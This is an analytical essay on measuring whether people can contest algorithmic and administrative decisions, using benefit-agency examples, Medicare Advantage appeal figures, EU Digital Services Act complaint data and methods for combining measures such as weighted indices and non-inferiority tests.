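People can get stuck at any of these steps. *Fair and Responsible AI* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2020) cites Sarah Myers West's study of social media users, who complained of unclear instructions, unanswered appeals and having no way to reach a human. In a preliminary analysis of submissions to an Australian government consultation, Lyons and colleagues found that contestation processes should be clear, easy to access and able to provide compensation.

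Yurrita and colleagues add that organisations have to define what people can contest, and that explanations should serve those people's legal representatives too. The agency could test its explanations by giving 50 claimants or their advisers a refusal letter based on a wrong income and asking them to write an appeal. It would then count how many identify the mistake and say what evidence would prove it. A comprehension quiz would not be enough, because someone can pass it and still write an appeal that gives a reviewer nothing to check.

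An agency can easily underestimate how hard it is to appeal if it asks only people who appealed, since they had the time to do it. It should also interview claimants who thought the refusal was wrong but gave up. Some may have lacked a printer, been unable to take a morning off work, or feared that complaining would count against them.

An organization can also process an appeal without really reviewing the decision. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or send supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If an appeal form has no space for new evidence, a reviewer can catch a misapplied rule but will probably miss an incorrect income figure.

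To find out whether justified appeals succeed, the agency can mix test appeals into reviewers' work. As with planted errors, it should publish how many justified test appeals reviewers grant (say, 45 of 50) and how many unjustified ones they grant (say, 10 of 50).

If the agency averages waiting times only for finished appeals, waits can look shorter than they are because the average leaves out the people who have been waiting longest. A better measure is the share of successful or still-waiting appellants who received their money within, say, 30 days of the refusal.

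### The correction rate

The agency can combine the steps into one figure:

correction rate = share of wrongly treated people who recognise the error × share of those who appeal × share of those who win

Here, recognising the error includes having learned of the decision, and winning includes getting a real review and the payment. Suppose the agency's two systems produce these results for every 1,000 claims:

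| | System A: algorithm alone | System B: caseworker with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 60 | 30 |
| Recognise the error | 50%, or 30 people | 80%, or 24 people |
| Appeal | 40% of those, or 12 | 50% of those, or 12 |
| Win | 75% of those, or 9 | 75% of those, or 9 |
| Correction rate | 15% | 30% |
| Unfounded appeals, all rejected | 8 | 8 |
| All appeals | 20 | 20 |
| Reversal rate | 45% | 45% |

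The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is 9 out of 20 for both systems. But System B corrects twice the share of its wrong refusals that System A does. After all appeals, 51 eligible people are still without their benefit under System A, compared with 21 under System B. An annual report that gave only appeals and reversals would not show this difference.

Because the formula multiplies the shares, the agency can calculate how much improving each step would raise the correction rate. If System A's reviewers granted every justified appeal, the rate would rise from 15% to 20%. If System A's letters were as clear as System B's, so that 80% of wrongly refused claimants recognised the error, it would rise to 24%, so rewriting the letters would do more good than retraining the reviewers.

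The rate also depends on which errors the agency counts. People rarely appeal against money they should not have received, so appeals correct almost no wrong grants. If the agency included wrong grants, System A would correct 9 of 100 errors (9%) and System B 9 of 120 (7.5%), and the ranking would reverse. The agency should count only wrong refusals when measuring what appeals do for claimants, and look for wrong grants in other ways.

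The agency also needs to decide what counts as a correction. A claimant may be correctly refused a benefit because her income is over the limit, then lose some hours of work and get the benefit on a new claim. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls this recourse. Counting it as a corrected error would overstate how well the appeals process works, because the first decision was right. If the agency wrongly refused a claimant in March and paid her on a new claim in June, that is only a partial success, because she may never receive the three months she was owed.

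Some corrections don't need an appeal from the person affected. If one successful appeal reveals that the wage file counts some people's pay twice, the agency can rerun every claim that used the file. If this corrected another 20 wrong refusals under System A, its correction rate would rise from 15% to 48% (29 of 60). This could be an advantage of the algorithm, since a program tends to repeat the same mistake in a way that engineers can trace, whereas learning that a caseworker misread one payslip gives the agency little help in finding errors in other files. The agency gets this advantage only if someone looks for the cause of the error behind each successful appeal.

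An average can also conceal a group that appeals don't help. Suppose the agency divides wrongly refused claimants by whether they read the letter in their first language:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First-language readers corrected | 6 of 40 (15%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Second-language readers corrected | 3 of 20 (15%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Everyone | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

System B is better overall but slightly worse for second-language readers. There were only ten of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the agency would need several months of cases to be sure. If the difference persists, the agency should find out at which step these claimants drop out. Translated letters may help them recognise errors, but won't help much if reviewers dismiss appeals written in poor English.

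### Why reversal rates mislead

A high reversal rate can mean that reviewers are good at finding errors or that the agency makes a lot of them. A low one can mean that most first decisions are right or that reviewers rubber-stamp them. Four invented offices, each with 100 appeals, illustrate this:

| | Justified appeals | Justified appeals that win | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good decisions, good review | 20 | 100% | 20% |
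| Bad decisions, bad review | 80 | 25% | 20% |
| Bad decisions, good review | 80 | 100% | 80% |
| Bad decisions, mediocre review | 80 | 75% | 60% |

The best and worst offices have the same reversal rate. If a minister set a target of no more than 20%, the third office could meet it by rejecting people who are right.

The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose the agency makes System A's appeal form much longer. All eight claimants with unfounded appeals give up, and so do six of the twelve with justified ones. The remaining six have overwhelming evidence and all win. The reversal rate rises from 45% to 100%, while the correction rate falls from 15% to 10%.

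### Rechecking decisions that nobody appealed

To calculate the correction rate, the agency needs to know how many people it wrongly refused. It can't learn this from appeals alone, so it has to recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

System A refuses 420 claims, and 20 of those refusals are appealed. Suppose the agency rechecks a random sample of 100 of the 400 refusals that weren't appealed and finds that 12 were wrong, which suggests 48 wrong refusals among the 400. It also rechecks all 20 appeals and finds that 12 were justified, including three that reviewers had rejected. The estimated total is 48 + 12 = 60 wrong refusals. Reviewers corrected nine of these, so the correction rate is 15%.

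However, a sample of only 100 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so the 400 unappealed refusals could include about 25 to 70 wrong ones. The correction rate could therefore be between 11% and 24%. The agency could narrow this range by rechecking more claims or combining several months.

The recheck also has to be more thorough than the original decision. An auditor who uses the same wage file will repeat its mistakes, so the agency should contact claimants and ask for payslips. The auditors shouldn't know which system made the decision, in case they trust one more than the other. If the agency finds that it wrongly refused someone, it should pay them, so that the recheck corrects errors as well as counting them.

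### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

US health insurance provides some of the largest published figures on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Many treatments need prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must agree in advance to cover them. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the insurers' reports to the government. The table compares its 2024 figures with those for traditional Medicare in 2022, the latest year with comparable appeals data.

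| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | 0.26 million |
| Denied | 7.7% | 27.6% |
| Denials that led to an appeal | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 80.7% | 28.7% |
| Denials reversed on appeal | 9.3% | 1.8% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. For Medicare Advantage, a "denial" includes a partial one, such as approving 10 of 14 therapy sessions, and a successful appeal may also have gotten the patient only part of what they wanted. The figures exclude withdrawn requests and disputes about payment for treatment already given. The appeals went to the insurer that issued the denial.

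The 80.7% reversal rate doesn't show that four-fifths of all denials were wrong, because people may appeal mainly when they have a strong case. KFF also notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. In that case, the insurer may have decided correctly on the evidence it had, even though the patient needed the treatment. The agency would have the same problem interpreting a reversal if a claimant sent her payslips only with her appeal, so it should record whether each reversal relied on new evidence.

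The correction rate depends on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong, which these figures can't show. Out of every 1,000 denials, 115 led to appeals and about 93 of those succeeded. If every reversal corrected an error and every failed appeal was unjustified, the possibilities are:

| Unappealed denials that were wrong | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 30% | 26% |
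| 80.7%, the same as among appeals | 11.5% |

The published figures are therefore consistent with both an appeals system that corrects every error and one that misses almost nine in ten. Rechecking a random sample of even a few thousand unappealed denials would greatly narrow this range.

Traditional Medicare is an example of how the reversal rate on appeal can mislead. In 2022, patients or providers appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and supplies, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed only about 1% of equipment denials, compared with about 5% of ambulance denials, even though equipment had the higher reversal rate.

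Insurers differ widely too. Centene lost 95.5% of appeals and had the second-highest denial rate, 12.3%. This pattern would be expected if Centene denied too much, but missing documents could also explain it. Kaiser lost 51.0% of appeals, but its members appealed only 1.6% of denials, so appeals reversed less than 1% of its denials. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, which may affect both what its doctors request and how they settle disagreements.

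Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, but KFF's figures don't separate those requests from the rest, so they can't show whether patients find it easier to get an algorithm's denial corrected than a person's. In January 2026 the government also began testing AI in prior authorisation for selected services under traditional Medicare in six states. A useful evaluation would record whether a program recommended each denial, whether a person changed the recommendation, and what a recheck found.

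### Complaints to online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge what platforms do with their posts and accounts, as well as decisions to leave up posts they have reported. Since the law took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

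The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when very large platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decided complaints (39.1%), according to Maynard's calculations in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, on his personal website. The figures come from the platforms' own reports and exclude Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

Reversal rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2%. The reversal rate is a poor substitute for an error rate, though Maynard calls it the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded one. SHEIN's figure doesn't mean that 93.5% of its removals were wrong, since sellers with a weak case may not bother to complain. YouTube's low figure could reflect accurate moderation, reviewers who rarely admit mistakes, or many hopeless complaints.

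Platforms don't report their number of decisions consistently, which makes it hard to calculate what share they reverse. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight platforms' transparency reports with the individual decisions they had sent to an EU database. For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database contains only 169.2 million. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content, and the database contains 0.17 million. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, which is 2.8% of the total in its report or 4.2% of the total in the database. Neither percentage is the share of wrong decisions that were corrected, because nobody knows how many decisions were wrong.

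TikTok also says that its automated moderation has a precision of 97.6%, which would mean that 2.4% of the posts it acts against don't break the rules. Across 258.7 million actions, that would be about 6.2 million mistakes, fewer than the 7.1 million decisions TikTok reversed. The figures may cover different decisions, since complaints can also concern human moderators' decisions or posts that TikTok left up. Even so, the mismatch is a good reason for an independent recheck.

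TikTok marked 91% of its moderation decisions in the EU database as fully automated. In the first half of 2026, its automated systems removed, without human review, 94.1% of the roughly 104 million uploads it took down (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Other platforms' records are less credible. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their reports but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it supposedly made them on the day users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Comparing reversal rates for human and automated decisions would therefore require better records.

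Under the DSA, platforms can't leave complaints entirely to automated systems. Moderators' workloads give a rough idea of how much attention people can give each complaint. TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for the EU, judging from Drecksler's figures. If they had handled all of its 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, each would have had to decide more than 30 every working day, on top of other moderation. That could leave enough time to review a short video, but not to settle a dispute that depends on context or local politics.

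Complaining can also be risky, because the DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in six months. Some of these people were probably flooding the system, but if YouTube's reviewers often wrongly reject complaints, others may have lost access for persisting when they were right. A recheck should therefore include complaints that platforms classed as abuse.

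Users who lose an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute body. In the second half of 2025, these bodies decided 7,770 disputes from users of very large platforms, and 85.5% went against the platform. That sounds as if independent reviewers find nearly all platform decisions wrong, but many such results involve no review of the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of the largest sources of published detail on these disputes, divides about 10,300 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026 as follows:

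| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Reviewed the content and disagreed | 1,714 |
| Platform didn't send the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 |

Users won 59% of the disputes in which the centre saw the content, and 88% when default wins are counted. The higher figure is a poor measure of contestability because most of these users never got a review, and a default win doesn't necessarily restore an account. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review the content in fewer than 150. Its decisions aren't binding, and platforms don't consistently report whether they carry them out. Users often wrote to complain that the process had let them down, even though most had officially won.

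Submitting a dispute is free, but a decision takes 65 days on average. One photographer in Czechia asked the centre to review the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Meta restored it in March 2026. That may be soon enough for a picture meant to last, but it could be far too late for a post about an election or a small business's only sales page.

### Checklists of contestability

An organisation can also assess contestability before anyone appeals, by checking whether its system has the features people would need to contest a decision. The *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) includes questions about how users can contest decisions, how the organisation reviews them and how transparent that process is. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) turn a questionnaire into a score from 0 to 1, the Contestability Assessment Scale.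 The assessor divides the points awarded for each of eight properties by the maximum, multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up.

Moreira and colleagues apply it to a system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays:

| Property | Weight | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Who can contest | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Record keeping | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
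| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Response to feedback | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

The radiology model scores more than half the available points, even though patients can't challenge its results and have no formal appeal process. Under the current weights, a system that let nobody contest anything would lose at most 0.12 for access and 0.07 for ease, so it could still score 0.81. Making the radiology model explainable by design would add 0.15, while making it free to contest a decision would add only 0.007. Moreira and colleagues give explainability the most weight because they consider it a foundation for the other properties. But a clear explanation doesn't help a patient who has nowhere to send her objection,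 so it would make more sense to cap the score at a low level if decision subjects can't appeal.

The score also doesn't use the number of people who appeal or win. One of the ten points for ease goes to systems that publish statistics on past appeals, even if few appeals succeed. Moreira and colleagues' mathematical definition of contestability, however, uses the success rate of the least successful group. The same measure applied to the correction rates in the language example would give System A 15% and System B 10%, which is useful information about the worst-served group that the questionnaire doesn't collect.

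People also mean different things by contestability. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) reports an interview in which a practitioner gave the example of a clinical system whose users could overrule its recommendation. That is valuable, but it lets the decision-maker disagree with the algorithm without giving the patient any way to contest the decision. System B could score well on a measure of this kind of contestability because its caseworkers can reject recommendations, even if claimants had no right of appeal.

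Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the scores rely on subjective judgements and may not suit every field. A checklist is still useful before a system starts, when there are no appeals to count, because it can show that nobody has arranged a translated form or a deadline for replies. Once the system is running, the correction rate is much better evidence of whether those arrangements work.

### Legal rights and reporting duties

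In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to contest significant decisions made solely by automated means. As with the right to an explanation, System B could fall outside this rule if a caseworker takes a real part in decisions, though claimants could still use the ordinary benefits appeal. The DSA gives platform users separate complaint rights. Companies that fall short can be fined up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that platforms must publish moderation data at least once a year, and very large ones twice.

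UK data protection law lets people contest significant decisions made solely by automated means, but it doesn't require organisations to publish how many people do this or how many succeed. Universal Credit claimants can ask the government to reconsider most decisions and then appeal to an independent tribunal, whether a person or a computer made the decision.

The US has no general federal right to contest an algorithm's decision, so people's rights depend on the field. For example, the government usually has to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away a benefit, and people can dispute errors in their credit reports. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to answer standard prior authorisation requests within 7 days instead of 14. They must also publish the shares of requests that they approve, deny and approve after appeal, but these figures don't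 show how many wrong denials they never reconsidered. Another rule would have made insurers examine how prior authorisation affects people with certain social risk factors, but the Trump administration announced in June 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

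## Combining the measures into one comparison

The agency now has several scores for each system, and they disagree. Vaccaro and colleagues call for measures that combine several criteria, but first someone has to decide how much of one criterion is worth giving up for another. These are the agency's results, with invented figures for feeling heard and speed:

| Measure | System A: algorithm alone | System B: caseworker with the algorithm |
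|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 15% | 30% |
| Feeling heard, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Days to a decision | 1 | 9 |

If being heard is one benefit among others, the agency can trade it against accuracy. But deciding more claims correctly can't make up for denying claimants a hearing that the agency owes them.

### Does procedure matter in itself?

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) that we should judge policies only by how they affect people's well-being. Procedure still counts on this view if, for example, a hearing makes claimants calmer, more trusting or more willing to comply, or satisfies people who simply like fair procedures. But Kaplow and Shavell object to giving fairness any further weight, because doing so will sometimes mean choosing a policy that leaves everyone worse off.

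The best argument for their view is that lost accuracy harms particular people. Suppose a procedure with hearings produces 20 more wrong refusals per 1,000 claims than one without. Twenty households then go without money they were entitled to, and a thorough audit could name them. It is hard to tell one of those claimants that her rent went unpaid so that others could feel listened to. (The agency's caseworkers make fewer wrong refusals than the algorithm, so this argument doesn't count against them.) In Grimon and Mills's child protection trial, injuries fell by around 30% when workers could see a risk score, so a service that withdrew the score because parents found it impersonal might leave more children injured.

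Economists have also tried to measure how much procedure contributes to well-being. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2004) uses the term "procedural utility" for the well-being people get from how something happens, apart from the outcome. Part of the evidence comes from Switzerland, where some cantons give citizens more power to vote directly on laws. Citizens of those cantons report being more satisfied with their lives. The difference is smaller among foreign residents, who live under the same laws but can't vote. The paper attributes this gap to the right to take part. Foreigners and citizens differ in other ways too, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

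This work is consistent with Kaplow and Shavell's view because procedural utility is a form of well-being, though people sometimes cite the work as proof that procedure matters in itself. The research shows that a count of results is incomplete if it leaves out how people experience the process.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends a stronger claim in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011). He contrasts applying a rule to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. A person has her own view of her situation, and an official who applies a rule to her must pay attention to it. On Waldron's account, an agency that refuses a claimant without considering her statement wrongs her, even if the refusal is correct and she never minds.

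The US Supreme Court faced this choice in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it considered whether the government could stop a man's disability payments before giving him an oral hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the money, how far a hearing would reduce the risk of error, and the cost to the government, and ruled that the payments could stop before the hearing. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that this calculation treated a hearing mainly as a way to avoid mistakes and neglected the claimant's dignity.

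Evidence can change what each side recommends. Someone who cares only about results should support hearings if they improve compliance or well-being enough to outweigh their drawbacks, and oppose them otherwise. Someone who thinks claimants are owed a hearing should stop defending a particular interview if tests with altered files show that nothing said in it ever affects a decision. She may also accept limits on hearings if they cause a great deal of harm, since few people think a right to be heard outweighs every harm.

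But no experiment can settle the underlying dispute. Two agencies could make identical decisions and have equally satisfied claimants, even though one reads the claimants' statements and the other secretly throws them away. If nobody ever finds out, a person who counts only results has no reason to prefer either agency, while Waldron would say that the second wrongs everyone who writes to it. Both agencies produce the same data, so the data can't show who is right. A survey in which 90% of people say they value being heard doesn't help either, because the person who counts only results will treat that as a preference, and Waldron's side will say that the duty never depended on popularity.

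It seems to me that the second agency does something wrong, but I also doubt that a hearing is worth any number of unpaid rents. People who share both reactions need a method that protects procedure without giving it unlimited weight.

### A weighted index

An index puts every measure on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds the products. Using one means accepting that a gain on any measure can make up for a loss on any other, which suits people who think procedure matters only for the outcomes it produces.

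Suppose the agency leaves speed aside and gives accuracy a weight of 70%, feeling heard 15% and the correction rate 15%. On a scale from 0 to 100, feeling-heard scores of 3.0 and 3.6 become 50 and 65. The totals are:

System A: 0.70 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.15 × 15 = 72.8

System B: 0.70 × 88 + 0.15 × 65 + 0.15 × 30 = 75.9

System B wins. But an analyst might object that nobody would consider a system with less than 80% accuracy, and that the best available is 90%. If 80% accuracy becomes 0 on the scale and 90% becomes 100, System A scores 100 for accuracy and System B scores 80:

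System A: 0.70 × 100 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.15 × 15 = 79.8

System B: 0.70 × 80 + 0.15 × 65 + 0.15 × 30 = 70.3

System A now wins easily, with the same data and weights. Saying that accuracy "counts for 70%" therefore means little until we know the two ends of each scale. Publishing the rate of exchange between measures is more informative. In the first index, one extra point on the feeling heard scale offsets a loss of 5.4 percentage points of accuracy, or 54 more wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. Managers who approved a 15% weight for feeling heard might well refuse that trade.

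An index can also hide a complete failure on one measure. In either version, if appeals were abolished and System B's correction rate fell to zero, its total would stay the same as long as its feeling-heard score rose from 3.6 to 4.8, which warm letters might achieve. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them prevents this, because a zero on one measure makes the whole index zero. The United Nations has combined the parts of its Human Development Index by multiplication since 2010, partly so that success in one area can't so easily make up for failure in another. The agency would still have to choose its weights and scales.

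Whoever runs an index can change the scores by changing which measures it includes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, gives private Medicare Advantage plans star ratings. *Your Advantage Plan's Star Rating Counts Appeals Timing and Members Lost* (Terzo, 2026) reports that CMS has decided to stop counting whether a plan handles appeals on time and how many members leave. A plan that does badly on both could then get a better rating without treating its members any better.

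### A profile with no total

The agency could publish the table of results and let readers judge. It can still rule out a system that is worse than another on every measure. Suppose System C, which uses less experienced caseworkers, has 87% accuracy, corrects 20% of wrong refusals, scores 3.2 for feeling heard and takes 10 days. System B does better on all four measures, so the agency can reject System C without assigning weights.

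This method makes no assumption about how much each measure is worth, but it rarely settles anything. Neither System A nor System B beats the other on everything. The problem gets worse as the agency adds measures. If two systems are equally likely to come out ahead on each of k independent measures, the chance that one of them wins on all k is:

2 × (1/2)ᵏ

With four measures this is 12.5%, and with ten it is 0.2%. An agency that wanted to protect a poor system could therefore keep adding measures until the system did well on one.

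Someone eventually has to choose, and a profile lets that person weight the measures without stating the weights. A profile is still worth publishing alongside any other method, because it lets readers who disagree with the agency's weights apply their own.

### Minimum thresholds

A threshold is a minimum that a system has to reach, however well it does on other measures. The agency might require 85% accuracy, a correction rate of 25% and a feeling-heard score of 3.5. System B passes all three, while System A fails on corrections and feeling heard. If several systems passed, the agency could choose the most accurate one.

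This method is natural for anyone who thinks the agency owes claimants a hearing, because no amount of accuracy can make up for falling below the minimum. It also suits legal duties, since answering the phone quickly doesn't excuse an agency for ignoring appeals.

The problem with the cut-off is that a system that corrects 24% of wrong refusals fails and one that corrects 26% passes, although claimants would hardly notice the difference. A system also gets no credit for far exceeding the minimum. If the agency raised its accuracy threshold to 89%, neither system would pass, and the agency would have to relax one of its demands or build a better system.

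Sampling error makes borderline cases harder to judge. When the agency rechecked 100 of System A's unappealed refusals, it found that the correction rate was probably between 11% and 24%, so it couldn't tell whether System A passed a 20% threshold. The agency has to decide beforehand whether the estimate must reach the threshold or the whole interval must lie above it.

### A non-inferiority test

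Medical researchers often compare a standard drug with a new one that is easier to take or has fewer side effects. Because of these advantages, the new drug only has to work nearly as well. The researchers set the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, called the margin, and test whether the true loss is smaller. The agency can use the same test to check whether any loss of accuracy from involving caseworkers is small enough to accept in return for the benefits.

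Suppose it sets a margin of 3 percentage points and draws a separate random sample of 1,000 claims for each system. System A gets 90% right and System B gets 88%, a difference of −2 points. The standard error of that difference is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. System B passes only if the entire interval lies above −3.

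| Claims per system | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2 points | −4.7 to +0.7 | Fails |
| 10,000 | −2 points | −2.9 to −1.1 | Passes |

With 1,000 claims each, System B might be almost 5 points worse than System A, or slightly better. It fails the test, but the agency doesn't yet know whether caseworkers reduce accuracy too much. With 10,000 claims each, System B passes even though the whole interval is below zero. It is almost certainly less accurate than System A, but the loss is within what the agency said it would accept.

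The agency should want more than 10,000 claims. If the true loss is 2 points, a study of that size has about a 62% chance of passing, and an 80% chance requires roughly 15,400 claims per system. The agency can greatly reduce the number of claims it needs by running both systems on the same ones. In its earlier trial, caseworkers fixed 30 of the algorithm's errors and added 50 of their own, and the other 920 claims don't affect the difference between the systems. Comparing the systems claim by claim narrows the interval to between −3.7 and −0.3 points with 1,000 claims. That interval still extends past the margin, but about 3,100 claims with the same pattern would bring it inside.

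Choosing the margin is a value judgement, just as choosing weights is. A margin of 3 points allows up to 30 more wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. Caseworkers alone got 76% right, 14 points below System A, so this margin would allow a new system to lose about a fifth of System A's advantage over them. The agency should also keep the original System A as the standard in later tests. If it compared each new system with the last one it accepted, accuracy could drop from 90% to 87% and then to 84%, even though each system passed its test.

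Passing the first test also doesn't show whether the caseworkers are worth having. The agency needs a second test, with its own minimum, for the improvement it wants from them, such as a rise of at least half a point in the score for feeling heard. Since System B's extra errors are wrong grants, an agency that cares more about wrong refusals should set its margin on cost-weighted error instead of plain accuracy.

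### Asking people to choose the weights

Instead of choosing weights itself, the agency could infer them from people's choices. In a choice experiment, participants see descriptions of two systems that differ in several ways and pick the one they prefer. One might be 90% accurate with no hearing, and the other 86% accurate with a hearing. After many such choices, researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to a system's appeal. A common model is:

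probability of choosing B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(U_B − U_A))

A system's U is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its estimated weight. If each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1 to U and a hearing adds 0.5, a hearing is worth 5 points of accuracy. If only System B offers a hearing, but it is 2 points less accurate than System A, then U_B − U_A is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the model predicts that 57% of people would choose System B.

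In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues ran an experiment on AI in Danish hospitals in which 1,027 adults chose between systems that differed in six respects. Whether a physician had final responsibility carried 46.8% of the total weight, whether the system could explain its decision carried 27.3%, and whether it had been tested for discrimination carried 14.8%. Accuracy, the type of decision and the severity of the disease together carried the remaining 11.1%.

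This is evidence that people care about more than accuracy, but it would be a mistake to copy the percentages into an index. Researchers calculate a feature's importance from the gap between its most and least attractive versions:

importance = gap for this feature ÷ sum of the gaps for all features

Accuracy will look unimportant if every system in an experiment is between 90% and 92% accurate, because it hardly varies, but it may outweigh the other measures if some systems are only 50% accurate. The agency should therefore use the range its real systems cover and report how much of one measure people would trade for another, such as how many wrong refusals they would accept in exchange for a hearing.

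Participants may also choose an option because its wording is reassuring, since people in the court experiments barely distinguished thorough from nominal review. The agency could show participants the reviewer's correction record before they choose.

People who think claimants are owed a hearing have a deeper objection. A choice experiment measures what the average participant prefers, and most participants will never claim the benefit. If 70% of taxpayers would give up other people's hearings for faster decisions, the agency learns about public opinion but still has a duty to the claimants. Elicited weights are more useful for choosing among systems that already meet the minimum standards.

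### Fixing the measures and margins in advance

The agency's data supported either system, depending on the scale of the index. The non-inferiority test has the same weakness. With 10,000 claims per system, System B passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2.5. Anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that gives the result they want and find a plausible justification for it.

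The remedy is to register the plan publicly, with a date, before anyone sees the results. It should include each measure and its formula, the weights or thresholds, the margin and the reason for it, the sample size, and how the agency will account for people who don't answer the survey. It should also specify what the agency will do after each possible result, because the comparison isn't a test if the agency would keep the caseworkers whether they passed or failed.

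A registered measure can still be a bad one. If the auditors find halfway through that their wage file counts some people's pay twice, they should correct the answer key, publish the change and report the results with and without the correction. Registration is meant to let outsiders see which choices the agency made before it knew whom they would favour.

### When a measure becomes a target

A measure that works in a study can stop working once people's pay or reputation depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control. The score tracked the goal because of how people behaved before it was rewarded, and the reward gives them a reason to find easier ways to raise the score.

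*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how English ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over. Staff had evidently adjusted some of the times, so the figures improved more than the service did.

Each of the agency's measures can be gamed in a different way. Caseworkers rewarded for feeling-heard scores could write sympathetic letters and leave the file unchanged. Fairness ratings are similarly easy to raise by adding a reviewer in name only. A speed target encourages caseworkers to refuse incomplete claims instead of asking for the missing payslip. Accuracy is harder to fake if independent auditors choose the cases at random, but caseworkers who know which cases the auditors will pick can take more care with them.

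The agency can reduce the damage by keeping some measures out of pay decisions and using them to check the ones it rewards. If people report feeling more heard, but tests with altered files show that caseworkers respond no better to new evidence, the rise probably came from the letters. The agency should also change the planted errors and test files regularly.

### A deployed example: Medicare's WISeR programme

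The US government is now scoring and paying companies for AI-assisted decisions on a large scale. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), the six-state test of AI in prior authorisation, began in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI and clinicians to review whether traditional Medicare should cover certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment or have the company check the claim before Medicare pays it.

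In its 2025 request for applications, CMS said that a clinician must review every refusal of an advance request, but that approvals do not require this review. The requirement can therefore prevent wrong refusals but not wrong approvals. This is sensible if refusing necessary care is the worse error and the clinician really reviews the case. When a company instead checks a claim before payment, a clinician reviews every claim, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, and so could also stop a wrong approval.

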